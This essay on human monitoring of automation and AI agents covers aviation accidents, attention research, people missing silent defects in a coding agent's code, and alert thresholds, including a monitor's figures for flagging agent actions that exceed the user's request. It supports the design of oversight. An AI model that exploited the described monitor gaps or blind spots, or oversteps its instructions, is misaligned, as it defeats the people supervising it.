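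Senders tried to design his dials so that people couldn't read them from the corner of the eye. The 2023 result suggests that his observers looked at fast dials partly because the movement caught their attention, and only partly because they had learned which dials were fast. But the students had only a few minutes with each arrangement, so experience may matter more for someone who has used the same cockpit for years. It seems unwise to count on users knowing where to look when a display or an AI agent is new to them.

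Wickens and colleagues extended SEEV to predict whether people notice an event as well as where they look. Their computer model moves a simulated eye around the cockpit twice a second, then makes an event appear somewhere. If the eye doesn't land on the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts it as missed. Repeating this a thousand times gives a miss rate.

They compared the predictions with pooled results from 25 simulator studies. Pilots in these studies missed an average of 32% of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the panel. For events outside the window, they missed 50% when the event was the first surprise of the experiment and 23% when it was a later one. However, the first-surprise studies more often included a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional picture of the route that keeps pilots looking down at the panel. Pilots missed 55%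 of outside events with that display and 33% without it, so expectancy probably matters less than the difference between 50% and 23% suggests.

The model's predictions came within 14 percentage points of the observed miss rates in all six conditions tested, with a correlation of 0.73. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation that strong about one time in ten. The researchers also acknowledge that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it fitted the data best, including the data from these 25 studies. The model can probably show which of two cockpit layouts is worse, but relying on its exact miss rates would be rash.

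### Looking without noticing

A person whose attention is on something else can also look straight at a thing and fail to notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit, or in some versions a woman with an umbrella, walked through the players for about five seconds. Of the 192 viewers, 46% did not notice.

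Experts also miss things they are not searching for. When Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) put a small picture of a gorilla into lung scans, 20 of 24 radiologists searching for cancer nodules missed it. An eye tracker showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. The gorilla was not a medical finding, so a radiologist could miss it and still do the job of finding nodules. But an AI agent's wrong action may well be something that the person checking its work is not searching for.

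Change blindness is the failure to notice that something has changed. In an experiment that Simons and Daniel Levin published in 1998, a researcher stopped pedestrians on a university campus and asked for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between the researcher and the pedestrian, and a different researcher took the first one's place while the door blocked the pedestrian's view. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed that they were now talking to someone else.

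The door hid the moment of change, as a monitor's other work does. Movement attracts the eye, but a person who was looking elsewhere sees only the new state and has to compare it with a memory of the old one to notice the change. If the autopilot's display switches from one abbreviation to another while the pilot is on the radio, the new abbreviation looks as normal as the old one.

Sarter's review includes a direct test of this in a Boeing 747 simulator with 20 experienced pilots. Three times, the experimenters made the autopilot's display show a mode that was wrong for the phase of flight, without changing how the aircraft flew. Each time, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the display, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed the error. The others may have seen the letters without taking them in, or read them correctly without realising what they implied, and an eye tracker cannot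 distinguish the two. In the article *Insight*, Barshi (2021) draws on his work as a NASA psychologist to describe a third possibility, that pilots sometimes see what they expect instead of what is there.

The figures in the worked example are therefore upper limits when nothing draws the monitor's attention to a deviation. If a person who looks every 15 seconds notices only half of the deviations they look at, they catch 33% of all deviations. Making deviations easier to notice would help much more than looking a little more often.

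### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock whose single hand moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. People watched it for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second, with only a slight further decline in performance after that. This fall in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

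Many laboratories have reproduced the vigilance decrement, but researchers disagree about how much it matters outside the laboratory. Peter Hancock argued in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that the decrement largely results from conditions that experimenters and designers impose. Few people would choose to stare at a featureless clock for two hours, and those who do it for an experiment have little reason to care about the result.

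A trial in English breast-cancer screening supports his doubts. Two specialists normally examine each woman's X-rays, working through a batch in the same order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had one of them work in reverse, so that they would not both reach the same woman's X-rays at the end of a batch. If detection fell seriously over a batch, this should have increased the number of cancers found. Among about 1.2 million women, the specialists found cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one, a difference that could easily be chance.

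This may not hold for people who watch machines. A screening specialist has to make a decision about every image and can look at it for as long as they like. Someone in a self-driving car has nothing to decide for long periods, and a hazard may be visible for only a few seconds. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) found that drivers in a simulated automated car detected fewer hazards as a 40-minute drive went on. The drivers knew it was a simulator, so the size of the effect on a real road is uncertain. Still, their task seems much closer to supervising an autopilot than reading X-rays is, so designers of such systems should probably expect detection to decline somewhat over time.

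### Complacency

A machine's reliability can also make people check it less. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation on a computer. The volunteers steered a marker with a joystick, managed fuel by hand, and monitored an automated system that normally detected and fixed engine malfunctions. When the system failed to do so, they were supposed to notice and fix the malfunctions themselves.

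For one group, the system dealt with a constant share of the malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the other group, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the constant system detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those with the varying one. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the engines to watch, and they detected nearly all of the failures. Evidently people could see the failures, but those with other work to do stopped checking a system that behaved the same way all the time.

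The volunteers were not pilots, and a machine that fails several times an hour doesn't represent a modern autopilot well. Later experiments made the failures rarer. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave people a single failure to find, and fewer of them caught it when it came late in the session. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested much more reliable systems and found that detection worsened as reliability rose. A review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

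Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Complacency means checking less often than the risk warrants, so proving it requires first working out how often that is. Even a perfectly sensible monitor who has other work to do will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine fails.

Suppose a machine makes one error an hour, each visible for 10 seconds, and missing one leads to half an hour of repairs. A glance then has a 1 in 360 chance of catching an error and saves five seconds on average, so it is well worth making if it takes one second. If the machine makes an error only once in ten hours, the same one-second glance saves only half a second on average. A person who stops looking is then right to do so, unless a missed error could do much more damage. If it could destroy an aircraft, glances remain worthwhile even when errors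 are extremely rare.

Moray and Inagaki were right that detection rates alone can't establish complacency, and that researchers should compare how often people look with how often they ought to. But their objection doesn't easily explain the 1993 result. The two groups faced roughly the same number of failures overall, so each look should have been about equally useful to both, yet one group caught more than twice as many failures as the other.

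Someone who checks a machine less often sees fewer of its errors, and may conclude that it has become more reliable and so check even less. For example, a developer who has stopped reading an AI agent's code changes can go a long time without finding a bad one. A history of good results can also turn approving an agent's requests into a habit. People may also put less effort into checking when they know that someone else will check too.

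### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed TriStar was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet over the unlit Everglades, and set the autopilot to hold that altitude while they investigated. The first officer struggled to remove the light fitting with the captain's help. The flight engineer went into a compartment below the cockpit to see whether the wheel was down.

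According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1973 report, someone probably pushed against a control column and released the autopilot's altitude hold without realising it. The aircraft began a descent too gentle to feel. When it was 250 feet too low, a chime sounded for half a second at the flight engineer's unoccupied station, but no one in the cockpit remarked on it.

An approach controller in Miami saw the aircraft's altitude displayed as 900 feet and asked the crew how things were coming along. He did not mention the altitude, since his equipment sometimes briefly showed wrong readings. The crew replied that they would turn back toward the airport. About 25 seconds later, the first officer said they had done something to the altitude, then asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The captain asked what was happening. The aircraft hit the ground within seconds, and 101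 people died. The nose wheel had been down all along, and the bulbs in its indicator light had burned out.

The altimeters had shown the descent correctly throughout. The Safety Board gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes. The deviation was visible for far longer than any reasonable gap between glances, so almost any regular scan would have caught it. But the crew's expectancy of a deviation was close to zero, because they had left holding altitude to a machine that normally did it well. The burned-out light was right in front of them and seemed urgent. The half-second chime was the only signal that might have drawn their attention back to the instruments.

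The crew had good reason to rely on the autopilot for a minute or two. Their mistake was that they all worked on the light and left nobody responsible for flying the aircraft.

### What improves noticing

A planned scan is a set order and rhythm for looking at the things that matter. One reason to expect it to help is that evenly spaced glances catch 67% of 10-second deviations at an average gap of 15 seconds, while random ones catch 49% (see the table above). A plan can also make up for low expectancy, because the monitor looks at the altimeter when its turn comes, even if they don't expect it to have moved.

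There is less direct evidence that training improves monitoring. Sumwalt and colleagues describe a US Airways programme in which instructors introduced subtle failures during simulator training, such as an autopilot that didn't level off at the right altitude. Trainees usually missed the first failure and sometimes the next, but by the third session they usually understood how to monitor better. This was the impression of people who helped create the programme, and they had not yet measured its effect. More than twenty years later, Sarter found wide agreement that pilots need to monitor better, but large gaps in knowledge about what an effective scan looks like. Experienced pilots spread their attention more widely and take in information faster, though this may come from knowing the aircraft well rather than from a scan pattern that an instructor could teach.

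Better evidence supports moving other tasks away from the moments when deviations are most likely. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues analysed 200 reports that airline crews had submitted to a confidential US incident database between 1992 and 1996. About three-quarters of the monitoring errors began while the aircraft was climbing, descending, approaching or about to descend. Programming the flight computer was the most common competing task, mentioned in 52 reports. Crews detected the error themselves in 100 of the 187 reports that gave this information, and air traffic controllers were involved in 84. When the error was detected, the aircraft was on average 1,100 feet from its assigned altitude, in the reports where this could be calculated.

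These are self-reported incidents, and altitude errors naturally happen when the altitude is changing. The reports don't show how often crews programmed the computer during a descent without problems. In 40% of the reports, the crew mentioned at most one other task, so a light workload doesn't guarantee good monitoring.

US Airways used these findings to rewrite its procedures. Pilots had to discuss the approach before starting the descent, and both had to watch the instruments during the last 1,000 feet of any altitude change. During quiet periods they could take turns monitoring, as long as each told the other when they stopped. Observers on the airline's flights had found that crews who discussed the approach after the descent began made 1.6 times as many errors in the rest of the flight as crews who discussed it earlier. Some of the late crews may have been rushed by something else, such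 as a last-minute runway change, that would have caused errors anyway. But the change takes almost no extra effort, and Eastern 401 crashed while its whole crew was occupied with the same extra task.

Another approach is to put important signals where the monitor is already looking. Students in the 2018 dial experiment caught 52.9% of crossings when the fastest dials were in the middle, a modest improvement on the 48.1% they caught with the layout that demanded the most eye movement. But a central position doesn't always make people attend to a signal. When Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated engine task to the centre of the screen, people still overlooked the system's failures.

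A signal in the line of sight can also hide something else. Head-up displays project flight information onto a transparent screen so that pilots can read it while looking outside. In the pooled simulator studies, pilots with these displays missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window, compared with 27% without them. Wickens and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which head-up displays helped with most other tasks, so the extra misses don't justify removing them. The higher miss rate does suggest limiting the displays to the most valuable information and using movement to signal critical changes, because peripheral vision detects movement well.

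The remaining remedy is to give the work back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same three-task simulation but had some volunteers do the engine task manually for ten minutes in the middle of the session. When the automation resumed, those volunteers detected more of its failures than people whose engine task had been automated throughout. The manual period may have restored their habit of looking at the engines or reminded them what a malfunction looks like.

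This was a laboratory study over a short session, and it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or how often people would need to repeat the period of manual work. The person also loses the machine's help for those ten minutes and may do the job less well, so it makes sense to schedule the manual period for a quiet stretch, when the person's mistakes are easy to correct.

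## How a monitor recognises that an action is wrong

A monitor who has noticed an action still has to judge it. They compare what they see with what they expect, and object if the difference seems too large to be normal variation. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 13,000 feet, but both pilots hear 3,000. One enters 3,000 in the flight computer, and the other checks the entry and confirms it because it matches the altitude they heard.

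apparent error = what the monitor sees − what the monitor expects = 3,000 − 3,000 = 0

actual error = what the monitor sees − what should be there = 3,000 − 13,000 = −10,000

Both pilots had misheard the number in the same way. The second pilot read the entry correctly but compared it with a wrong expectation, so looking again would not have helped. He would have caught the mistake at a glance if only the first pilot had misheard, but if he alone had misheard, he would have objected to a correct entry.

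To predict what a machine should be doing, a monitor needs to know the machine's goal, its current mode, and how it behaves in that mode. A monitor that is mistaken about any of these can see a wrong action and not recognise it as wrong.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion means being wrong about which mode a machine is in or what it does in that mode. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) looked for it by having 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular services, and six were finishing their training on it.

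Just before take-off, the pilots had to say how they would abandon it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle moves the levers that control engine thrust. Below 64 knots, it moves them to the take-off power setting and pushes them forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle. At 64 knots and above, it leaves them where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described pulling the levers back and braking but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. One of the four who did mention it didn't know why it was necessary.

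During the approach, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Two symbols disappeared from the pilot's display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, even though they were looking straight at the display. A missing symbol is hard to notice because only someone who expects it can tell that it has gone.

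Sarter and Woods designed the flight around situations where they expected trouble, so these results don't measure how often pilots are confused on ordinary flights. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. What pilots say they would do in an aborted take-off may also differ from what they would actually do. But the experienced pilots clearly outperformed the trainees on only three tasks, probably because rare situations give even experienced pilots few chances to discover what they have misunderstood. In the debriefing, one comment was "I never knew that I did not know this."

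### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul, hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, describes how a change of mode contributed to the crash.

Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal descent path. To descend faster, the flying pilot selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". In that mode the autopilot flies the aircraft to a preselected altitude. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This made the autothrottle switch to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed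 the mode change.

The flying pilot had not called out the first mode change either, according to the NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*. He made that change just before the monitoring pilot set the flaps, so the monitoring pilot may well have been looking at something else.

At 500 feet, the airspeed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach, and was still dropping quickly. Anyone who believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed would have seen the number they expected. But the thrust levers were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. The NTSB held that these two signs should have made the crew abandon the approach. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer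 do so.

Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, wrote that each pilot said soon afterwards that the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and maintained the selected speed. The flying pilot told investigators he was "astonished" when it did not. Cox thought the automation had worked as designed. FlightGlobal reported from the NTSB's hearing that other 777 and 787 pilots had shown a similar lack of understanding.

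Asiana admitted that its crew had failed to monitor the airspeed, but argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain it. KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. A retired Boeing test pilot testified that the autothrottle would not "wake up" from HOLD. The Lincoln Daily News described this design as consistent with Boeing's philosophy of leaving the pilot in charge.

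The NTSB named the crew's errors as the main cause and listed the system's complexity, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. That ranking seems fair, since the crew had an airspeed display and a duty to watch it, and the NTSB also attributed their poor monitoring to fatigue and workload. But when other pilots share the crew's wrong expectation, replacing the crew won't get rid of that expectation.

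The NTSB recommended that Asiana reinforce the callouts pilots make when they change autopilot settings. A callout lets the other pilot compare the new mode with what they think should happen next. At San Francisco, a callout would have included "flight level change" but not HOLD, because the autothrottle entered HOLD as a side effect of a pilot moving the thrust levers. The monitoring pilot could have expected HOLD only if he knew that rule; otherwise he had to read the display to discover it. An advisory group to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted that redesigning such systems would take a long time, and concluded that both pilots must meanwhile understand the current mode and what it controls.

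### Out of the loop

The Asiana pilots expected the wrong thing, but someone who leaves the decisions to a machine may expect hardly anything, because they haven't worked out what ought to happen. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made decisions in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The conditions ranged from doing the task by hand to full automation, and in the intermediate ones the person kept part of the decision. The expert system then failed, and the people had to continue without it.

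Endsley and Kiris measured people's situation awareness and how long they took to decide after the failure. People with lower awareness took longer, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. People still perceived the information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer.

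One possible remedy is to automate less of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. The National Academies committee later concluded that these levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

The committee also described the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves results when it works but can worsen them when it fails. Suppose a higher level of automation saves ten minutes on each routine job but adds an hour to each job where it fails. It saves time overall as long as it fails on fewer than one job in seven. The average time saved is a poor guide, however, if a single failure can destroy an aircraft.

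Researchers dispute both the scale and the effect. Critics of "levels of automation" say the levels have little scientific basis and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Endsley and Kaber reply that researchers can use the levels to study systematically how different divisions of work affect people, and that a system can change level as it runs. The critics have a point about design, since an engineer can't work out from a single number what each partner needs to see. The levels still seem useful for comparing experiments.

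Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find the lumberjack effect's trade-off when they tested trained operators in realistic nuclear plant simulations. Experts with rich displays may keep track of what the automation is doing better than volunteers can in a simple laboratory task. It is therefore better to treat the effect as a risk to test for in each system than as a law.

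The National Academies committee expected problems to be worst when AI carries out a whole function, from gathering information to acting on it. Coding agents now often work this way.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

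One result was missing, leaving results for 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of them (39%). After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they chose 4 or 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so high confidence was weak evidence that they had resolved it.

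Most participants did check. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond running the required checks, but often this was only rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its own code. The researchers' records show where the 43 unsuccessful attempts broke down:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person tested nothing specific to the task's requirements | 29 |
| The person tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
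| The person produced a result that exposed the defect and misread it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

People who produced a revealing result usually understood it, in 30 cases out of 35. The main difficulty was producing one. The six defects show why:

| What the code should do | What it did instead | A test that reveals the defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
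| Subtract refunds from a member's total | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund should leave zero | 9 of 12 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capitals | Separated them again when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" should stay merged | 6 of 12 |
| Keep each member's earliest waiting-list request | Kept the first one listed | List a member's later request first | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Kept the first reading listed | List an old reading before a newer one | 4 of 12 |
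| List everyone who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | One member in two classes should appear in both | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged back-to-back ones | A class ending at 10:00 and one starting at 10:00 should stay separate | 1 of 12 |

A test can reveal a defect only if the code gives a wrong answer for the input being tested. In the last task, that happens only when one class ends at the exact minute another begins, so a person could try dozens of ordinary timetables and see the right answer every time. They also need to know what the right answer is, because someone who isn't sure how the code should treat back-to-back classes can't tell that its output is wrong.

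What participants tested probably mattered more than how long they spent. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but the longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest. The refund task had the best result and took only 6.1 minutes on average, while the back-to-back classes task had the worst and took 8.7.

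Knowledge of programming helped people resolve the silent defects. The seven people who called themselves advanced resolved 57% of them and the six beginners resolved 17%, although the exact percentages mean little with so few people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants also improved, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They saw their first results between the two sets, and one later reported starting to suspect a trap. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so suspicion was justified much more often than it would be with a good agent at work. The tasks were also short, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of what professional developers catch, though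 the gap between confidence and success is worrying in any setting.

Participants resolved 50% of silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 9.1% when one correct task came in between. This result is the least certain, but it looks as though a failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them.

The first figure is 12 of 24 tasks, from 12 people, and the second is 1 of 11 tasks, from only six people. If the second count had been 3 instead of 1, the figure would have been 27% instead of 9.1%. If all the tasks are treated as independent, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 71% for the first figure and from 0.2% to 41% for the second. Tasks done by the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers' test allowed for this and gave a 4.6% probability that a difference this large would arise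 by chance.

The paper's totals also disagree by one task. It gives a rate of 40% for the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure, which makes 14, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate is 18%. The groups also had different mixes of tasks, which the researchers tried to adjust for. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which is about as strong a claim as it supports. It would be unwise to rely on one visible failure to keep people alert, or to assume that their alertness disappears after one success.

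### Showing the action, the reason and the expected outcome

A machine can help its monitor form the right expectation by showing more than its output. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed a model of agent transparency based on the three levels of situation awareness. The agent shows its current state, goals and actions at the first level, its reasoning at the second, and the outcome it projects and how uncertain that is at the third. A robot accompanying soldiers might show its battery level and next waypoint, then explain that it chose the route to save time, and then predict that it will still arrive late.

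van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent machines. Nine measured situation awareness, and their results were either an improvement or no effect. One study found a benefit when it froze the simulation and questioned people about what was happening, but none when people rated their own awareness. Workload rose in only two studies, which is reassuring, since extra information takes effort to read.

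The effect of transparency on performance depended on the person's job. When people had to accept or reject an agent's proposals, three studies found that more transparency led to better decisions, and none found that it led to worse ones. The effects on response time were mixed. People who supervised a machine and could intervene also tended to do better with more transparency. For people who only watched, the evidence was unclear, partly because most of those studies gave them nothing to do that could reveal a mistake.

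Skraaning and Jamieson ran two experiments with licensed nuclear operators in which displays showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled. With these displays, operators responded faster and noticed more deviations. In a third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of a whole plant and showed its activity on separate screens. The operators' awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations, perhaps because the new screens drew their attention away from the plant.

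Overall, the review supports transparency when a person is deciding on a specific proposal, but offers less support for its value when the person has other work to do. In 12 of the 17 studies, participants had no expertise in the job they were simulating, and some samples were as small as ten. The National Academies committee added that transparency helps only once the person is paying attention to the machine.

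### When explanations make people accept errors

An explanation can also persuade someone to accept a mistake. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a language model's answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

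In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the way through mazes with an AI system's advice. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made the advice easy to check. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation that reduces the effort can make checking worthwhile. An explanation that only sounds sensible gives people another reason not to check.

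In the refund task, for example, "I handled refunds and cancellations consistently" is a fluent and true explanation of the defective code, but it doesn't reveal the defect. Almost anyone can see that the code is wrong when told that "a £40 charge followed by a £40 refund leaves £40 to pay".

### What a display should state

These failures suggest four things a machine should state when someone has to judge its work. The monitor needs the intended result, or they may compare the action with the wrong goal. They need the current mode, described by its effect, because the word HOLD did not make it clear to the Asiana crew that nothing was controlling their speed. They need the next step, so that they can object before it happens. They also need a test that would reveal a failure, because participants in the coding study produced revealing evidence in only 35 of the 71 tasks with silent defects.

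| What to state | Autothrottle on Asiana 214 | Agent writing the refund code |
|---|---|---|
| Intended result | Approach speed of 137 knots | Refunds reduce the member's total |
| Current mode | HOLD: not controlling speed | Editing the file directly; only basic checks run |
| Next step | Thrust stays at idle unless a pilot acts | Hand over the code for release |
| Test that would reveal failure | Is the speed below 137 with the levers at idle? | Does a £40 charge with a £40 refund leave £0? |

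The last line is the hardest for a machine to get right because, as in the invoice example, an agent can build its own misunderstanding into the test. The line should therefore show the actual numbers, not just a green tick, so that the person can compare them with what they expected. Even this may not be enough, since Dissanayake and colleagues cite 2026 research in which programmers judged AI-written test conditions poorly and with too much confidence.

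An agent that never considered back-to-back classes won't offer an example of them. Asking for one example per requirement and a list of untested requirements partly addresses this. Knowing how a particular agent tends to fail would help the person choose further tests, but *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared patterns of AI error. Dissanayake and colleagues also propose showing what passing checks establish and which requirements remain untested, but they have not tested whether this improves detection.

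The nuclear experiments suggest putting these statements where the person already works. A pilot would see them next to the airspeed display, and a developer would see them next to the button that accepts the code.

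## Alerts and requests for approval

A display helps only someone who looks at it, so designers also give machines ways to interrupt people. An alert, such as a stall warning, goes off when the machine detects a possible problem. A request for approval stops the machine before it acts and leaves the person to judge whether anything is wrong, as when a coding agent pauses for permission to run a command. Both take time and attention, which people tend to stop giving if the interruptions are nearly always pointless.

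### How often an alert is right

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, describes a detector that scores every action for how suspicious it looks and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Harmful actions usually score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful actions also flags more harmless ones. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the detector flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, and the base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful.

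Suppose a coding agent takes 1,000 actions and five are harmful, a base rate of 0.5%. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 4.5 of the five on average, along with about 50 of the 995 harmless actions. The developer gets about 54 alerts, and only 8% of them are true. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

share of alerts that are true = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

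| Detector | Harmful actions flagged, out of 5 | False alarms | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% hits, 5% false alarms | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| Perfect hits: 100% hits, 5% false alarms | 5.0 | 49.8 | 9% |
| Stricter threshold: 64% hits, 0.5% false alarms | 3.2 | 5.0 | 39% |
| Better detector: 90% hits, 0.5% false alarms | 4.5 | 5.0 | 47% |

Catching every harmful action would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1 and produce nearly all the alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% while still catching 90% of harmful actions would raise that share to about 47%, but a stricter threshold alone can't achieve this. If the scores of both kinds of action follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough for a 0.5% false alarm rate catches only 64% of harmful actions, down from 90%. Keeping the rate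 at 90% requires a detector that separates the two kinds of action better.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real figures for this trade-off. A fast filter checked the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of those that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked for. Adding a slower, more careful check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If five in every 1,000 actions were harmful, the second check would raise the share of alerts that were correct from 5% to 51%, but about one more harmful action would be missed for every 2,000 actions checked. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 real cases.

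### Distrust of alarms

People learn how often an alarm is right and respond accordingly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had people work on another task while alarms went off. Each group heard alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. The rest responded to nearly all of them or nearly none.

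If people carried this habit over to the coding agent's alerts, they would respond to 8% of them. The detector flags 90% of harmful actions, so the developer would act on about 7% of harmful actions. With the better detector, the developer would act on about 43%. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't test reliability as low as 8%, but it shows how false alarms can lead people to ignore harmful actions even when a detector flags most of them.

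The value of checking alerts, like that of glancing at a reliable machine, depends on how much harm a miss would do. If 8% of alerts are true, a developer checks about 12 to find one harmful action, which makes sense if the action would have deleted a customer database but not if it would have misspelled a heading. Checking only 8% of the alerts because 8% are true is harder to justify, since if they all look alike, the developer should check either all of them or none.

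False alarms also seem to do more damage than misses. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, 2007), 32 students steered a marker while a fallible detector helped them monitor a system. A detector that missed problems made them rely less on its silence. A detector prone to false alarms did the same, but also made them respond less to its alerts and hurt their overall performance more.

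Evidence from real work is more reassuring. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

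These controllers could see the traffic and judge each alert for themselves. Distrust is probably more dangerous when the person has no other evidence, as with the Miami controller who doubted the altitude his display showed for Eastern 401.

### Graded alerts

A detector can report how suspicious an action is instead of only whether it passed the threshold. Suppose the detector in the worked example shows a red alert for actions above the strict threshold and an amber one for those that pass only the loose threshold:

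| Alert | Harmful actions | False alarms | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.2 | 5.0 | 39% |
| Amber | 1.3 | 44.8 | 3% |

The developer can respond to the eight red alerts immediately and go through the 46 amber ones during a break. The developer can tell from the grades which alerts need a prompt response, even though the detector is no better than before.

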